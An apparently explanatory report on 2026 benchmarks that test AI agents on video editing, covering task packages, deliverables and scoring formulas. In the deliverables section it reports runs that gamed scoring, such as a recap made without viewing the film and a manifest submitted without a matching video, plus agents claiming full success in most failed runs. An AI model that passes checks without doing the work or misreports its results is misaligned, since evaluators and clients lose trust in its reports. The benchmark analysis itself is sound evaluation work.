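# Evaluating AI agents on video editing and other long creative production tasks

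## Video editing as a task for an AI agent

Video editing turns recorded pictures and sound into a finished video. An editor chooses which stretches to keep, puts them in order, decides how long each one stays on screen, and fits speech, music and graphics around them. Since May 2026, several research groups have published benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring) in which an AI system must do all or a substantial part of this work. The system's output may be a list of cuts, a repaired clip or a complete commercial.

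### From footage to finished video

Post-production is all the work done between the end of shooting and the release. Its stages have a usual order, but editors constantly move back and forth between them.

Editing starts with logging, in which someone watches the footage, notes what each clip contains and marks the usable takes (a take is one attempt at filming a shot). The editor then puts the chosen takes in story order to make a rough cut, which usually runs too long and sounds bad. In the fine cut, the editor trims individual shots, sometimes by a frame or two, swaps one take for another and adjusts the pace until satisfied with the result. A frame is one still picture, and video commonly has 24 or 25 per second.

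The editor then works on the sound, cleaning up the dialogue, adding effects and music, and balancing the levels. Color work matches shots from different cameras or times of day, then gives the video an overall look. Titles, captions and other graphics go on top. The last stage is delivery, when the editor exports a file with the length, aspect ratio, frame rate and format that the client ordered. Even a good edit fails at this stage if the aspect ratio is wrong.

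Few jobs need all of this. Of 56 editing assignments examined in *Timeline-Bench* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026), 46 need music and 45 need titles, captions or other on-screen text, but only seven involve lining up picture with separately recorded sound.

Three kinds of editing job matter most in this report: assembly, repurposing and repair. In assembly, the editor builds a first edit out of many clips, usually following a script or a storyboard (a shot-by-shot plan in drawings or words). Repurposing turns long material into something short, such as a trailer from a film or a one-minute social clip from a talk. Repair fixes a problem in an existing edit, such as an echo, a color shift or two scenes in the wrong order. *AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which designed its tasks with 20 people from the industry, places assembly at the rough cut and repair at review and finishing.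 Repurposing involves the whole sequence of stages on a smaller scale. It is also the most open-ended of the three, since a trailer never has the single right answer that a repair often has.

### How an agent edits

A language model by itself only produces text. To edit video, it needs a harness, the program that gives the model its tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Gupta and colleagues call the model and harness together an agent. By this definition, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in the company's own harness, Codex, is one agent, and the same model in the open-source harness OpenCode is another. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses "agent" for only the model and its prompting, and treats the harness as separate. The broader definition suits editing benchmarks better because nearly every score is for a model and a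 harness together.

The agent receives a brief and source footage. The brief is a written assignment that states the purpose, audience, content and delivery requirements. Source footage here includes any accompanying sound, stills and graphics. The agent exports a render, the playable video file. For many tasks, the benchmark's builders also have a finished human edit of the same material, called the reference edit, which they withhold from the agent and use for comparison. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task.

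Some agents edit as people do, by moving a mouse through a program such as Premiere Pro, and Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CutVerse*, test only that. Elsewhere agents mostly write code. Their main tool is ffmpeg, a free program without windows or buttons that cuts, joins and converts media on a typed command. The line

`ffmpeg -ss 60 -t 14 -i film.mp4 clip.mp4`

writes a new file containing the fourteen seconds that start one minute into the film.

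Finding out what is in the film is harder. As Gupta and colleagues note, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models of September 2026, accept text and still images but not video or sound. Agents therefore convert the film into text and still images. A speech recognition program such as Whisper transcribes the soundtrack with timestamps, and ffmpeg can extract one frame per second and arrange the frames in a contact sheet, a single image that covers minutes of video.

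Cao and colleagues print the log of one repair that used all these tools. The agent was Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. It received a 235-second clip of a Formula 1 broadcast in which the benchmark's builders had planted a fault. It also received a complaint, written in the style of a client, which did not include the fault's type or position. The agent had to submit a corrected video and a report.

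The agent first inspected the file with ffprobe, ffmpeg's companion tool, which showed 11,750 frames at 50 per second. It then made a contact sheet, searched for abrupt changes in the picture and plotted the frequencies in the soundtrack, but found nothing wrong. Next it transcribed the commentary, which gave lap counts and driver positions, and enlarged the corner of the picture that held the leaderboard. The enlarged leaderboard showed the lap counter and running order jumping out of sequence at around 156, 176 and 193 seconds, because two neighboring stretches of the race had been swapped.

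The repair took one ffmpeg command, which split the video at 156.46, 176.18 and 193.78 seconds and rejoined the four pieces with the middle two swapped. The agent confirmed that the new file still had 11,750 frames and wrote its report. The whole run took 86 tool calls, 18.4 minutes and about $4.47 in model fees. Cao and colleagues call the diagnosis correct and say it showed the deepest reasoning about meaning that they saw in any repair, so the run is not typical. No single frame of the broken video was faulty, so finding the error depended on knowing that laps in a race count upward.

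### What "long-horizon" can mean

Researchers often describe editing tasks as long-horizon. The term has at least four meanings, and a task can be long in one sense and short in another.

Human working time is the most intuitive measure of a task's length. Cao and colleagues put their tasks at half an hour to a week of human work. This indicates how demanding a task is, but it is a poor guide to how long an agent will spend on it, since the agents in their experiments had a limit of 30 minutes and 200 turns per task.

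Chen and colleagues instead define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. CutVerse's tasks are clearly long-horizon by this definition, with an average of 18.7 steps and a maximum of 239. Yet the expert recordings of all 186 tasks total only 2.43 hours, or about 47 seconds per task. The number of steps also depends on what counts as one, which may be a single mouse drag or a command that rebuilds an entire timeline.

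*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the steps a task requires from the steps a run actually takes. Repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty, so a long log may reflect failures, or time spent searching, rather than a task that requires many steps. In the Formula 1 repair, the edit needed only three cut points, and the agent made most of its logged calls to find them.

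Length of footage is easy to report and affects how much an agent has to inspect and keep track of. In Timeline-Bench, it ranges from 2.3 minutes to four hours, with a median of 12.4 minutes. It can mislead because it leaves out still images. One assignment, a travel commercial about Delhi, is made from 603 photographs and less than fifteen seconds of video. Long footage also does not necessarily require a long context, the amount of material a model can take in at once. Chen and colleagues point out that a harness can handle a long task with a short context by summarizing as it goes, at some risk of losing what matters.

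A task's length can also mean the number of decisions that depend on one another, which is probably the sense that fits editing best. Replacing a shot can change the meaning of the narration over it, as Gupta and colleagues observe, and changing its length can upset the pacing and the synchronization. Forty trims under a single piece of music are harder than forty unrelated trims because each one shifts everything after it. Such dependencies are hard to count, which may be why papers report hours, steps and minutes instead. Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when success depends on keeping track of earlier results, respecting dependencies or recovering from mistakes over many interactions, and they set no threshold for the number of steps. By that standard, editing a three-minute clip with tight musical cues could be a longer task than removing the silences from an hour-long lecture.

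### Answering questions about edits, and altering pixels

An older line of research tests models on their understanding of already edited videos. *VEU-Bench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,382 test questions about shots, cuts and transitions, on clips that average about six seconds. Models must identify, for example, the type of shot in a clip, or the kind of cut that joins two shots and its purpose. The eleven models tested did poorly, some worse than random guessing. But a small model that the team trained on about 45,000 similar examples scored about the same as GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, so at least part of the poor results came from a lack of vocabulary and practice.

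*VEBENCH* (Deng, Du and colleagues, June 2026) comes closer to an editor's work, with 3,080 questions of two types. Some ask which technique was used at a given cut and offer five options. The techniques include the J-cut, where the next scene's sound starts before its picture, and the L-cut, where the old scene's sound continues under the new picture. The rest simulate a small editing decision. The model receives a short edited clip from an interview and several candidate videos, and has to choose the video that best extends the clip and give the start and end of the segment to use.

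The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 39.55% overall, the average of 34.65% on techniques and 44.44% on choosing footage. The models did far worse at locating the segment. Deng and colleagues scored this by dividing the time that the model's segment and the correct one share by the total time the two cover together. A perfect answer gets 1, and a segment from the wrong video gets 0. Gemini averaged 0.11, and every other model averaged 0.01 or less.

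Those figures are a weak guide to the systems of late 2026, because the models date from 2024 and 2025. Most of them also could not take several videos at once, so the team joined the candidates into one video averaging almost sixteen minutes. InternVL3, one of the models tested, accepts 64 frames, or roughly one for every fifteen seconds of such a video, which is far too few to find an exact cut.

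Even a perfect score on questions about editing would leave most of an editor's job untested. The question writer has already found the interesting cut or narrowed the footage to a handful of candidates for a single slot. An agent given a brief and four hours of interviews has to do this itself. Its choice of opening limits what can come next, and it has to produce a file that plays, with the sound in the right place. For media files in general, *MMTB* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes question answering, where the recording is background for a written answer, from its own tasks, which end in a file that a program can check.

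"Video editing" can also mean changing the picture itself. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, distinguishes sequence-level editing, which decides what footage enters the cut and in what order, from frame-level editing, which alters pixels inside a shot. *CoVEBench* (2026) tests frame-level editing with 626 instructions to change features such as the subject, background or camera movement in 416 clips of 3 to 21 seconds. A model could follow these instructions perfectly without ever choosing between two takes, because each task involves only one clip. An agent can also do much production work without being able to edit at the frame level. *FrontierVideo* (FrontierVideo Bench Team, 2026) bars agents from calling image or video generators.

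Six benchmarks from 2026 test production work more directly, but they require different outputs. *MEDit-Bench* (Ogata, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the footage and a short message that the edit should convey, but no editing tools, and requires only a list of cuts. Others require a finished video, sometimes with a manifest, a structured file that records choices such as which clip fills which slot.

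| Benchmark | Month (2026) | Tasks | Input | Deliverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticVBench | May | 100 | Source video or loose clips, with a brief, storyboard or synopsis | Video, plus a manifest or report |
| CutVerse | May | 186 | Instruction and a live session in professional media software | The requested operations, done by mouse and keyboard |
| MMTB | May | 105 | Instruction with audio and video files | Selected file, timestamps, data record, edit list or processed media |
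| MEDit-Bench | July | 180 | One video of 7 to 18 minutes and a message | List of start and end times |
| Timeline-Bench | September | 56 | Brief with footage, sound and graphics | Finished video |
| FrontierVideo | November | 100 | Reference video or screenplay, plus any supplied assets | Editable project and its render |

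## What the agent must hand in: videos, manifests, reports and edit lists

Benchmarks often require a second file along with the video, such as a list of the clips the agent used or a description of the fault it repaired. Clients usually want only the video, but the second file makes scoring easier because some editing choices are hard to recover from a finished video. The drawback is that the second file may not match the video.

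### What each file can prove

A render is the best evidence of what an audience would get. Software can measure its length, picture size and frame rate, and people can watch it. But it shows little about how the agent made it. Cao and colleagues print the log of a run in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made a 60-second recap of *KNEAD*, a short comedy about a 1950s housewife and alien possession. The agent never looked at a frame of the film. It wrote the narration from the brief alone, voiced it with a text-to-speech program, cut four clips at fixed times and generated a three-note chord as music. The run took 21 tool calls and eight minutes, and cost about $0.20. The video met the brief's formal requirements and scored higher than any other run on AgenticVBench's repurposing tasks.

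It also takes work to find out from a render which clips an agent chose. In Timeline-Bench, Gupta and colleagues use code that matches the frames and soundtrack of the finished video against the source footage. A manifest makes this unnecessary. It is usually a JSON file, a text format with named fields that a program can read directly. For a storyboard with three slots, it might contain:

`{"slot_1": "clip_07.mp4", "slot_2": "clip_02.mp4", "slot_3": "clip_11.mp4"}`

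A program can compare these three names with an answer key and get an exact score. But a manifest can be correct even if no video with those clips exists. In another run that Cao and colleagues print, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to put nine shuffled clips back in order and submit both the order and the reassembled video. The log, which omits some steps, shows the agent writing the list and checking that it was in the output folder, but shows no step that makes a video. The run still got a perfect score because the formula uses only the order in the list.

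An edit list identifies the chosen clips by their start and end times in the source footage, as in MEDit-Bench's lists of cuts. For plain cuts, this is almost as good as a render, since a program can build the video from the list. The list omits anything its format has no field for, such as the level of the music or a dissolve between two shots. It also doesn't show whether the agent can export a working file.

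A report is a written account, usually in Markdown, a plain-text format. In a repair task, the agent uses it to state the type of fault and where it occurs. This diagnosis helps to distinguish an agent that found an echo from one that happened to reduce it by filtering the whole soundtrack, but it can't show that the agent applied the fix. General claims of success are very weak evidence that an edit worked. In Timeline-Bench, agents claimed full success in their closing messages in 93% of all runs, and in 95.5% of the runs whose edit failed a test. A report is more useful when it includes details that code can check, such as times.

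In *FrontierVideo*, which also requires the editable project, the evaluator runs that project to obtain the main score.

### The files AgenticVBench requires

AgenticVBench has four task families: assembly, repair, repurposing and sequencing (restoring the order of shuffled shots). Tasks in the same family have the same kind of input, deliverable and scoring rule. In every family, the agent must hand in a video and one other file.

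| Family | Tasks | Input | Required files | What the scoring uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 18 | Storyboard and candidate clips | `solution.mp4`, `solution.json` | The clip listed for each slot |
| Sequencing | 28 | Shuffled shots and a synopsis | `solution.mp4`, `solution.json` | The listed order of the shots |
| Repair | 18 | Faulty video and a complaint | `fixed.mp4`, `report.md` | The video and, for some faults, the reported times |
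| Repurpose | 36 | One long video and a brief | `final.mp4`, `report.md` | The video, by code and yes-or-no questions |

In assembly and sequencing, the scoring formulas use only the manifest, so they measure how well agents choose and order clips. An agent could get full marks with a badly joined video. As Cao and colleagues describe them, the yes-or-no questions for repurposing are about the video rather than the report. They cover format, picture, narrative and sound, with deductions for serious violations.

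The verifier, the code that scores a deliverable by fixed rules, compares the agent's account with its video only in repair tasks. It does so for faults that an editor fixes by cutting: filler words, false sentences and repeated frames.

### Comparing the reported cuts with the video

For these faults, the agent has to report the time ranges it removed. The verifier checks how many of them are right. It then deletes the reported ranges from the faulty original and compares the result with the agent's render. Cao and colleagues call this the honesty check. A similar check compares the soundtracks by cross-correlation, which measures how well two signals line up. If either comparison fails, the reward is zero, however accurate the reported ranges are.

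Suppose the faulty video is a 60-second talk with three filler words, at 12.0–12.8, 30.5–31.5 and 47.2–47.8 seconds. The verifier accepts a range if its start and end are each within 0.2 seconds of the correct times.

An agent reports the ranges 12.1–12.8, 30.5–31.4 and 47.2–47.8 seconds, and all three are close enough. Together they last 2.2 seconds, so the verifier's own version is 57.8 seconds long. If the agent's render matches that version, the reward is 1.

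Suppose the agent submits the same ranges, but a mistake in its ffmpeg command leaves the last filler word in. Its render lasts 58.4 seconds. The two videos match for the first 45.6 seconds, which is where the third cut should be once the first two have shortened the video by 1.6 seconds. After that, the agent's render runs 0.6 seconds behind, so the check fails and the reward is 0.

| Ranges the agent reports | What its render leaves out | Correct ranges | Render matches report | Reward |
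|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three filler words | All three | 3 of 3 | Yes | 1 |
| All three filler words | The first two | 3 of 3 | No | 0 |
| The first two | The first two | 2 of 3 | Yes | 0.67 |
| Three harmless pauses | The three pauses | 0 of 3 | Yes | 0 |

An agent therefore does better if it reports two cuts and makes both than if it reports three and makes only two. Passing the check shows only that the list matches the video, as it does exactly in the last row, where the agent has repaired nothing.

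"Honesty" is a strong word for this, because the verifier can't distinguish a false claim from a mistake. It could even reject a perfect video. An agent might remove the filler words one at a time and record each one's position in the partly edited file. The earlier cuts would shift the third filler word to 45.6–46.2 seconds. The verifier would delete that stretch from the original, get a different video and give a reward of 0. The instructions have to make clear that all times refer to the original file.

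The paper is also inconsistent about two details. Its list of required files for repair contains only the video and the report, but its description of the verifier refers to ranges in JSON without naming a file. It also defines the share of correct ranges in two ways. The table above follows the appendix, where the score is the share of true faults that the agent found. In the main text, the score is the share of the agent's reported ranges that are correct, which would give the third row a 1. Under the appendix's definition, but not the main text's, an agent could remove several seconds of good speech, report the cut and lose no points, unless the change in length broke a separate rule on duration.

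The verifier applies that rule and several others before any of these comparisons. It also gives zero for a missing file, the wrong video format, unreadable JSON, or an exact or near-identical copy of the faulty input.

### What a task package contains

To run many agents on the same task, a benchmark's builders need more than footage and a brief. They have to fix the working conditions and the scoring too. Heo and colleagues divide each MMTB task into five parts, which suit most of the other benchmarks as well:

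- an instruction, with the goal and the required deliverable but without the answer
- a workspace, where the agent finds the media files and does its work
- the tools the agent may use
- an output schema, which fixes the name, location and format of the file to submit
- an evaluator, which scores the submitted file

The output schema matters because the evaluator checks only one location for the file. In one MMTB task, the agent has to find mismatches between a narration and the picture and list them in `mismatches.json`. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept inspecting the video until its ten minutes ran out and never wrote the file, so it scored zero regardless of what it had found.

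Timeline-Bench, MMTB and FrontierVideo all package their tasks in the Harbor format. Harbor is a framework for running agents on tasks in isolated environments, and it grew out of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. According to Harbor's *Overview*, a task is a folder with this structure:

```
instruction.md    the assignment
task.toml         settings
environment/      the files that define the workspace
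solution/         a script that solves the task
tests/            a script that scores the result
```

The environment is usually a container, an isolated system with its own files and programs, so every agent starts with the same version of ffmpeg and the same footage. The settings include the time limit, the memory and whether the agent has internet access. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, Harbor copies the tests into the container and runs them, and the test script writes its result to a reward file. The result may be a single number, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, or several named measurements.

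Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* lists two changes from the older format that matter for media tasks. Rewards no longer have to be all or nothing, so a subtitle file that is slightly out of sync can earn partial credit. The new folder layout also makes it harder to accidentally build the tests into the agent's container, which sometimes happened before and could let an agent read how its work would be scored.

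Since May, Harbor (2026) has offered stronger separation by letting the tests run in a separate environment. This environment can have its own software and memory, and it receives only the output files that the task's builders have listed in the settings. The tests can't examine anything else the agent left behind, so if a task involves scoring a project as well as a video, its builders must list both.

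The solution folder is optional. Its script lets the builders confirm that a task is possible and that the tests accept a correct answer. This works well for a programming problem, but an editing brief has no single correct answer, so Gupta and colleagues' solution scripts make a deliberately crude video that meets the delivery requirements. This confirms that the length and format tests work, and reveals nothing about good editing. To validate the content tests, the researchers use the human reference edit. They also damage real edits in one way at a time, for example by muting the sound, freezing the picture or reordering sections, to confirm that the tests reject them.

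Such checks matter because a faulty package can look like a hard task. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, which selects 82 tasks from 54 benchmarks available in the Harbor format, reports that tasks no leading agent solves are often broken. The verifier may not match the instruction, or the instruction may not define success clearly enough. An editing task would have this fault if its brief asked for "about a minute" and its test rejected anything over 60 seconds.

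### From freelance listings to MMTB's 105 tasks

MMTB (MultiMedia-TerminalBench) has the widest range of deliverables of the six benchmarks. Heo and colleagues began with 163 scenarios, each based on a public web page about paid work. Most of the pages were listings on the freelance sites Upwork and Fiverr. The others came from casting calls, professional forums and documents on industry standards.

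The listings described the type of work but did not include the files, so Heo and colleagues used substitute media when they turned each scenario into a Harbor task. Most of the media were free-to-use real recordings from sources such as NASA and Wikimedia Commons. The team added synthetic material where a task needed a controlled fault or a scripted conversation.

They then removed or revised tasks in three stages. Automated checks confirmed that the container could be built, that the media would download, that the reference solution passed and that doing nothing failed the task. Trial runs with baseline agents identified tasks that were too easy. Finally, people reviewed the remaining tasks for shortcuts, unrealistic situations and duplicates. This left 105 tasks with 536 media files.

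Removing the easy tasks helps the benchmark separate strong agents from weak ones, but the remaining tasks no longer represent the original listings. An agent that solves 40% of MMTB could probably solve more than 40% of the scenarios Heo and colleagues started with.

The files are also short. The audio and video total 6 hours and 54 minutes, with a median of 80 seconds per task. The longest task, based on a single lecture, has almost 49 minutes. Only 40 of the tasks are in media production, a category that includes film and broadcast work, subtitles, podcasts and game footage. The others include coaching musicians and actors, documenting meetings and turning photographs of receipts into data.

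The deliverable depends on the job:

- In a task on choosing between musical takes, the agent submits the name of one file.
- Other tasks require a timestamp, or the start and end of an interval.
- A task about a recorded meeting requires a table of what the speakers were referring to when they pointed at something.
- In an editing task, the agent combines three videos and a sound file into one clip.

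Agents most often have to hand in structured data. Going by the paper's breakdowns, at least 60 of MMTB's 105 tasks end in a JSON file or a plain-text table (CSV). A high score would therefore mostly show that an agent can find things in recordings and write them down precisely, which is closer to logging footage than to editing it.

Each task's evaluator scores the submitted file between 0 and 1, and each task has its own threshold for success. Heo and colleagues report binary success, which is the share of tasks whose score reaches the threshold, and partial success, which is the mean of all the scores. If an agent scores 1, 0.64 and 0 on three tasks that each have a threshold of 0.9, its binary success is 33% and its partial success is 55%.

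The 0.64 is a real score from a task in which the agent had to correct subtitles that were out of sync by a constant amount. The agent worked out the correction from a transcript but got it wrong by 0.7 seconds, so every subtitle in its file was off by that much. Partial credit separates this run from one that produced no file, although a client would probably reject the subtitles.

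## Tasks with one correct answer: choosing clips, ordering shots and repairing defects

AgenticVBench also gives partial credit. In three of its four task families, each task has a single correct answer, so a formula can assign the credit without anyone's taste affecting the score. In Assembly, the answer is the original clip for each slot of a storyboard. In Sequencing, it is the original order of the shots, and in Repair, it is the video as it was before the benchmark's builders damaged it. These tasks leave out many of the decisions that editors make, and each formula has peculiarities that make a score such as 0.38 easy to misread.

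### How 20 people's work became four task families

Cao and colleagues screened about 50 people and accepted 20. Four worked in traditional film studios, four in studios that make films with AI, and three as independent creators. The other nine, nearly half the group, worked for companies that build video AI, the industry whose products the benchmark tests. They also had the least experience, four years on average.

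Each of the 20 independently wrote briefs for complete jobs from their daily work, with time windows and delivery requirements. The research team went through the briefs with them, looking for types of long, realistic production jobs whose results could be verified with code or yes-or-no questions. Four types met these conditions and came up in all four professional settings. They became the task families Assembly, Sequencing, Repair and Repurpose, the last of which is open-ended.

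The second condition excluded judging how a video looks without a reference and coming up with ideas without structured requirements. When the experts later wrote the scoring questions for Repurpose, they also rewrote or removed any that depended on a preference between two plausible edits. This is a large exclusion because an editor with two good takes of the same line often chooses by the feel of the performance, and AgenticVBench cannot score that choice.

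The benchmark's website, which ameddserM (2026) shared on the forum Hacker News under the title *The first benchmark to test AI agent's video editing capability*, gives one reason for insisting on verification. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and is rewarded for correct results, has worked in mathematics and programming because those fields already had reliable ways to check an answer. Creative work mostly lacks them, and the benchmark's builders want to supply some for film.

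The experts wrote every Repurpose task. For the other three families, the research team designed procedures for making wrong clips and planting faults, then produced tasks in batches from public videos, and experts reviewed each task. The tasks reflect the experts' knowledge of how editors work and what standards apply, but none is a real client's job. Before accepting a task, the team also tested the scoring code on reference answers, malformed files and deliberate attempts to cheat.

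### Assembly: choosing the right clip

An Assembly task has a storyboard with three to six slots. Each slot describes a shot in prose and gives four cinematic properties: shot size (how much of the subject fills the frame), camera angle, lens and camera movement. The agent also gets a shuffled pool of clips, three for every slot. One of the three is the clip from the original film, and the other two are distractors that AI tools made to resemble that clip. The 18 tasks draw on nine films and average four slots each, which makes 216 clips in all.

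Each distractor differs from the original in only one of the four properties. For example, it might show the same woman at the same window, but in a wide shot instead of a close-up. The team made each distractor by redrawing the first frame with Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, then animating it with the video generator Seedance 2.0.

An agent could pass such a test just by spotting which clips are AI-made, so Cao and colleagues chose their source films from the 2025 Runway AI Film Festival, where the originals are AI-generated too. They also removed the sound from every clip, because the generators could not reproduce the original soundtrack and an agent could have identified the right clip by its audio.

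The design may still let an agent pick the original clip without reading the storyboard. Suppose the original is a close-up from a low angle, one distractor is a wide shot from a low angle, and the other is a close-up from a high angle. Two of the three clips are close-ups and two use a low angle, so only the original matches the majority on both properties. This shortcut works only when the two distractors change different properties, and the low scores in May suggest that agents were not using it.

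The score adjusts for lucky guesses:

score = (r − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here r is the share of slots that the agent filled correctly, and k is the number of clips competing for each slot (three). If an agent gets two of four slots right, r is 0.5 and the score is (0.5 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.25. With three slots right the score is 0.63, and with one right it is −0.13. The clips for all the slots come in one pool. An agent that works out which three belong to each slot, and then picks among them at random, averages zero.

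Scores on the benchmark run from 0 to 1, so the scoring code may count negative results as zero. If it does, random guessing on four slots would average about 0.15, and very low scores would be even weaker evidence of ability than they seem.

In May 2026 the best agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, with 0.38. The human reference was 0.81, from film students who did a sample of the tasks. Ignoring failed runs and any rounding up of negative scores, the formula converts these figures back into shares of slots:

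- GPT-5.5: 1/3 + 0.38 × 2/3 = 0.59
- human editors: 1/3 + 0.81 × 2/3 = 0.87

So in a typical task with four slots, the agent filled two to three correctly and the humans filled about three and a half. The agent's score is less than half the humans' score, but its share of correct slots is about two-thirds of theirs.

The humans also missed about one slot in eight. They may have been careless, or some distractors may fit the storyboard about as well as the original does. If the distractors are the cause, an agent can't reach a score of 1 by skill alone.

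To find out what agents rely on, Cao and colleagues reran the five best agents in the family three times each with changed instructions. Removing the prose description of each slot lowered the average score by 27 points out of 100, while removing the camera movement changed it by about one point. They conclude that agents choose clips by the prose descriptions and gain almost nothing from the cinematic properties, which human editors treat as the main criteria.

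The first result is not surprising, because an agent can hardly tell which clips belong in which slot without the description. The five agents can't have averaged more than 38 points with the description, so they averaged at most 11 without it, which is close to guessing.

The camera movement result is more informative. Suppose half the slots have a distractor with the wrong movement, and an agent gets every slot right. Without the movement field, it would have to guess with even odds in those slots, unless the prose revealed the movement. It would then get a quarter of all slots wrong, and its score would fall from 1 to 0.63. The observed loss of one point suggests that the agents were barely using the field.

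It is less clear whether the same holds for the other three properties, since the researchers give a figure only for movement. Shot size and camera angle are visible in a single still image, while movement shows only when an agent compares several frames from the same clip. Agents can make this comparison. *VIVID* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added tools to existing harnesses for viewing and comparing clips. In one task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used them to compare shot size and camera movement, and picked all four correct clips out of twelve.

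### Sequencing: putting shots back in order

For each Sequencing task, Cao and colleagues cut a video into 7 to 20 clips and shuffled them. The agent gets the clips and a one- or two-sentence summary, and must restore the original order. The 28 tasks average 13.7 clips and come from 27 videos of more than 15 kinds, including commercials and AI-generated films.

The score is (1 − ND) × LIS × ADJ. For a video of n clips, the three terms are:

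- ND, or normalized distance: the number of places by which each clip is out of position, added up over all clips and divided by the largest total possible, which is n²/2 rounded down.
- LIS, or longest increasing subsequence: the size of the largest set of clips that are in the right order relative to one another, divided by n. The clips in the set need not be next to each other.
- ADJ, or adjacent fidelity: the share of the n − 1 cuts that join two clips which also follow each other directly in the original.

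Swapping the first two of five clips gives the order 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. Two clips are each one place off, and the largest possible total is 12, so ND is 2/12 and the first term is 0.83. Four of the five clips (1, 3, 4 and 5, for example) are in the right relative order, so LIS is 0.8. Of the four cuts, only 3–4 and 4–5 appear in the original, so ADJ is 0.5. The score is 0.83 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.33.

Other mistakes with five clips give quite different results:

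| Submitted order | Mistake | 1 − ND | LIS | ADJ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | First two clips swapped | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | Opening clip at the end | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | Second and third clips swapped | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | Ending before the beginning | 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 |

Swapping two neighboring clips in the middle lowers the score more than swapping two at the start, because it breaks three cuts instead of two. In the last row, the agent got three of four cuts right and made one large mistake, but it scored zero. The same mistake lowers the score less in a longer video. With 14 clips, close to the benchmark's average, swapping two neighboring clips in the middle gives a score of 0.70.

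Cao and colleagues chose multiplication so that random orders would score very low and a good result on one term could not hide a bad result on another, and it does both. A random order of 14 clips would average about 0.34 if the score were only 1 − ND, but it averages about 0.01 when all three terms are multiplied. Strict scoring also makes editorial sense, because one misplaced shot can put an effect before its cause and make the surrounding shots confusing.

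But the three terms overlap, so one mistake usually lowers all of them. The formula also treats all swaps alike, even though swapping two views of a city skyline may do no harm and swapping a gunshot and a fall ruins the scene. Some source videos, such as commercials and collections of camera shots, may make sense in more than one order, but only the original order gets full marks.

The steep penalty is reasonable for ranking agents, but it makes the score a poor guide to how much work an editor would need to fix the result. A simpler figure, the share of tasks in which the agent got the whole order right, would help. Cao and colleagues define this measure, which they call strict match, but their main results use the product.

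The human editors averaged 0.90. With 14 clips per video, they would get this score if they ordered the clips perfectly in two videos out of three and swapped two adjacent clips in the third. The best agent in May, GPT-5.5 in the open-source harness OpenClaw, averaged 0.29. An agent could reach that average by solving three videos in ten and failing the rest completely, or by making a few mistakes in every video.

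The best runs combined several kinds of evidence. The nine clips mentioned earlier lasted only 0.6 to 2 seconds each, too short to tell much of a story. To order them, Gemini 3.1 Pro put three frames from each clip into one grid, transcribed the speech, and extracted the on-screen subtitles. Names and dialogue that continued from one clip to the next helped establish the order. The run took 67 tool calls and 22.6 minutes, and cost about $1.38.

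Yu and colleagues describe a task in which the main clue was visual. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol linked a shot of someone carrying a vacuum cleaner upstairs with a shot of it standing beside the same staircase. It used this link and the speech in other clips to put all ten clips in the right places.

Cao and colleagues also gave the five best agents a paragraph describing what happens in the video, so that the agents only had to match clips to events. The average score rose by 22 points, but since none of these agents had averaged more than 29 before, they still averaged 51 at most. The researchers conclude that agents have real difficulty working out order from pictures. The result partly supports this, but one paragraph can't describe 14 clips individually, and several shots of the same event may still look interchangeable.

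### Repair: finding a fault and fixing it

The 18 Repair tasks use professional videos such as films, news, advertisements and interviews. Each has one planted fault, which affects a single stretch of the video. The fault can be one of ten kinds:

- In the sound, the fault is background noise, echo or the distortion of loud passages.
- In the picture, it is a color shift, blur or a loss of sharpness.
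- On the timeline, it is a pair of shots in the wrong order, filler words, repeated frames or a factually wrong sentence.

For sound and picture faults, the benchmark's code measures three versions of the video: the faulty one, the clean original and the agent's. It then places the agent's version on a scale between the other two:

s = (agent's version − faulty version) / (clean original − faulty version)

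The code limits s to between 0 and 1 and reverses the direction for measurements where lower is better. The sound measurements cover how natural the audio is, how intelligible the speech is, and how close the waveform is to the original. The picture measurements are PSNR, which compares two images pixel by pixel, and SSIM, which compares their structure and equals 1 for identical images.

Suppose that a stretch of video is blurred and its SSIM with the clean original is 0.70. If the agent sharpens it and raises this to 0.85, it has covered half the distance to 1, so s is 0.5. The reward combines this with a second score, for leaving the rest of the video alone:

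reward = 0.9 × score inside the damaged stretch + 0.1 × score outside it

If the agent changed nothing else, its reward is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. If it sharpened the whole video and completely spoiled the clean parts, it would still get 0.45. In a four-minute video with ten damaged seconds, the other 230 seconds count for only a tenth of the reward, and a client would certainly care more about them than that. But a larger weight on the clean part would reward agents that change almost nothing, since they keep all the points for that part. The code already gives zero to a copy of the faulty video. It also gives zero to a file with the wrong format or audio sample rate, so a zero can mean that an agent failed to find the fault, or that it fixed the fault but exported the file incorrectly.

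The paper gives inconsistent weights. A table of its experimental settings lists 5% for format, 35% for locating the fault and 60% for the edit. Yu and colleagues repeat the 0.9 and 0.1 formula, but for one repair they also report how well the agent located the swapped shots. The code may therefore record more than the formula uses.

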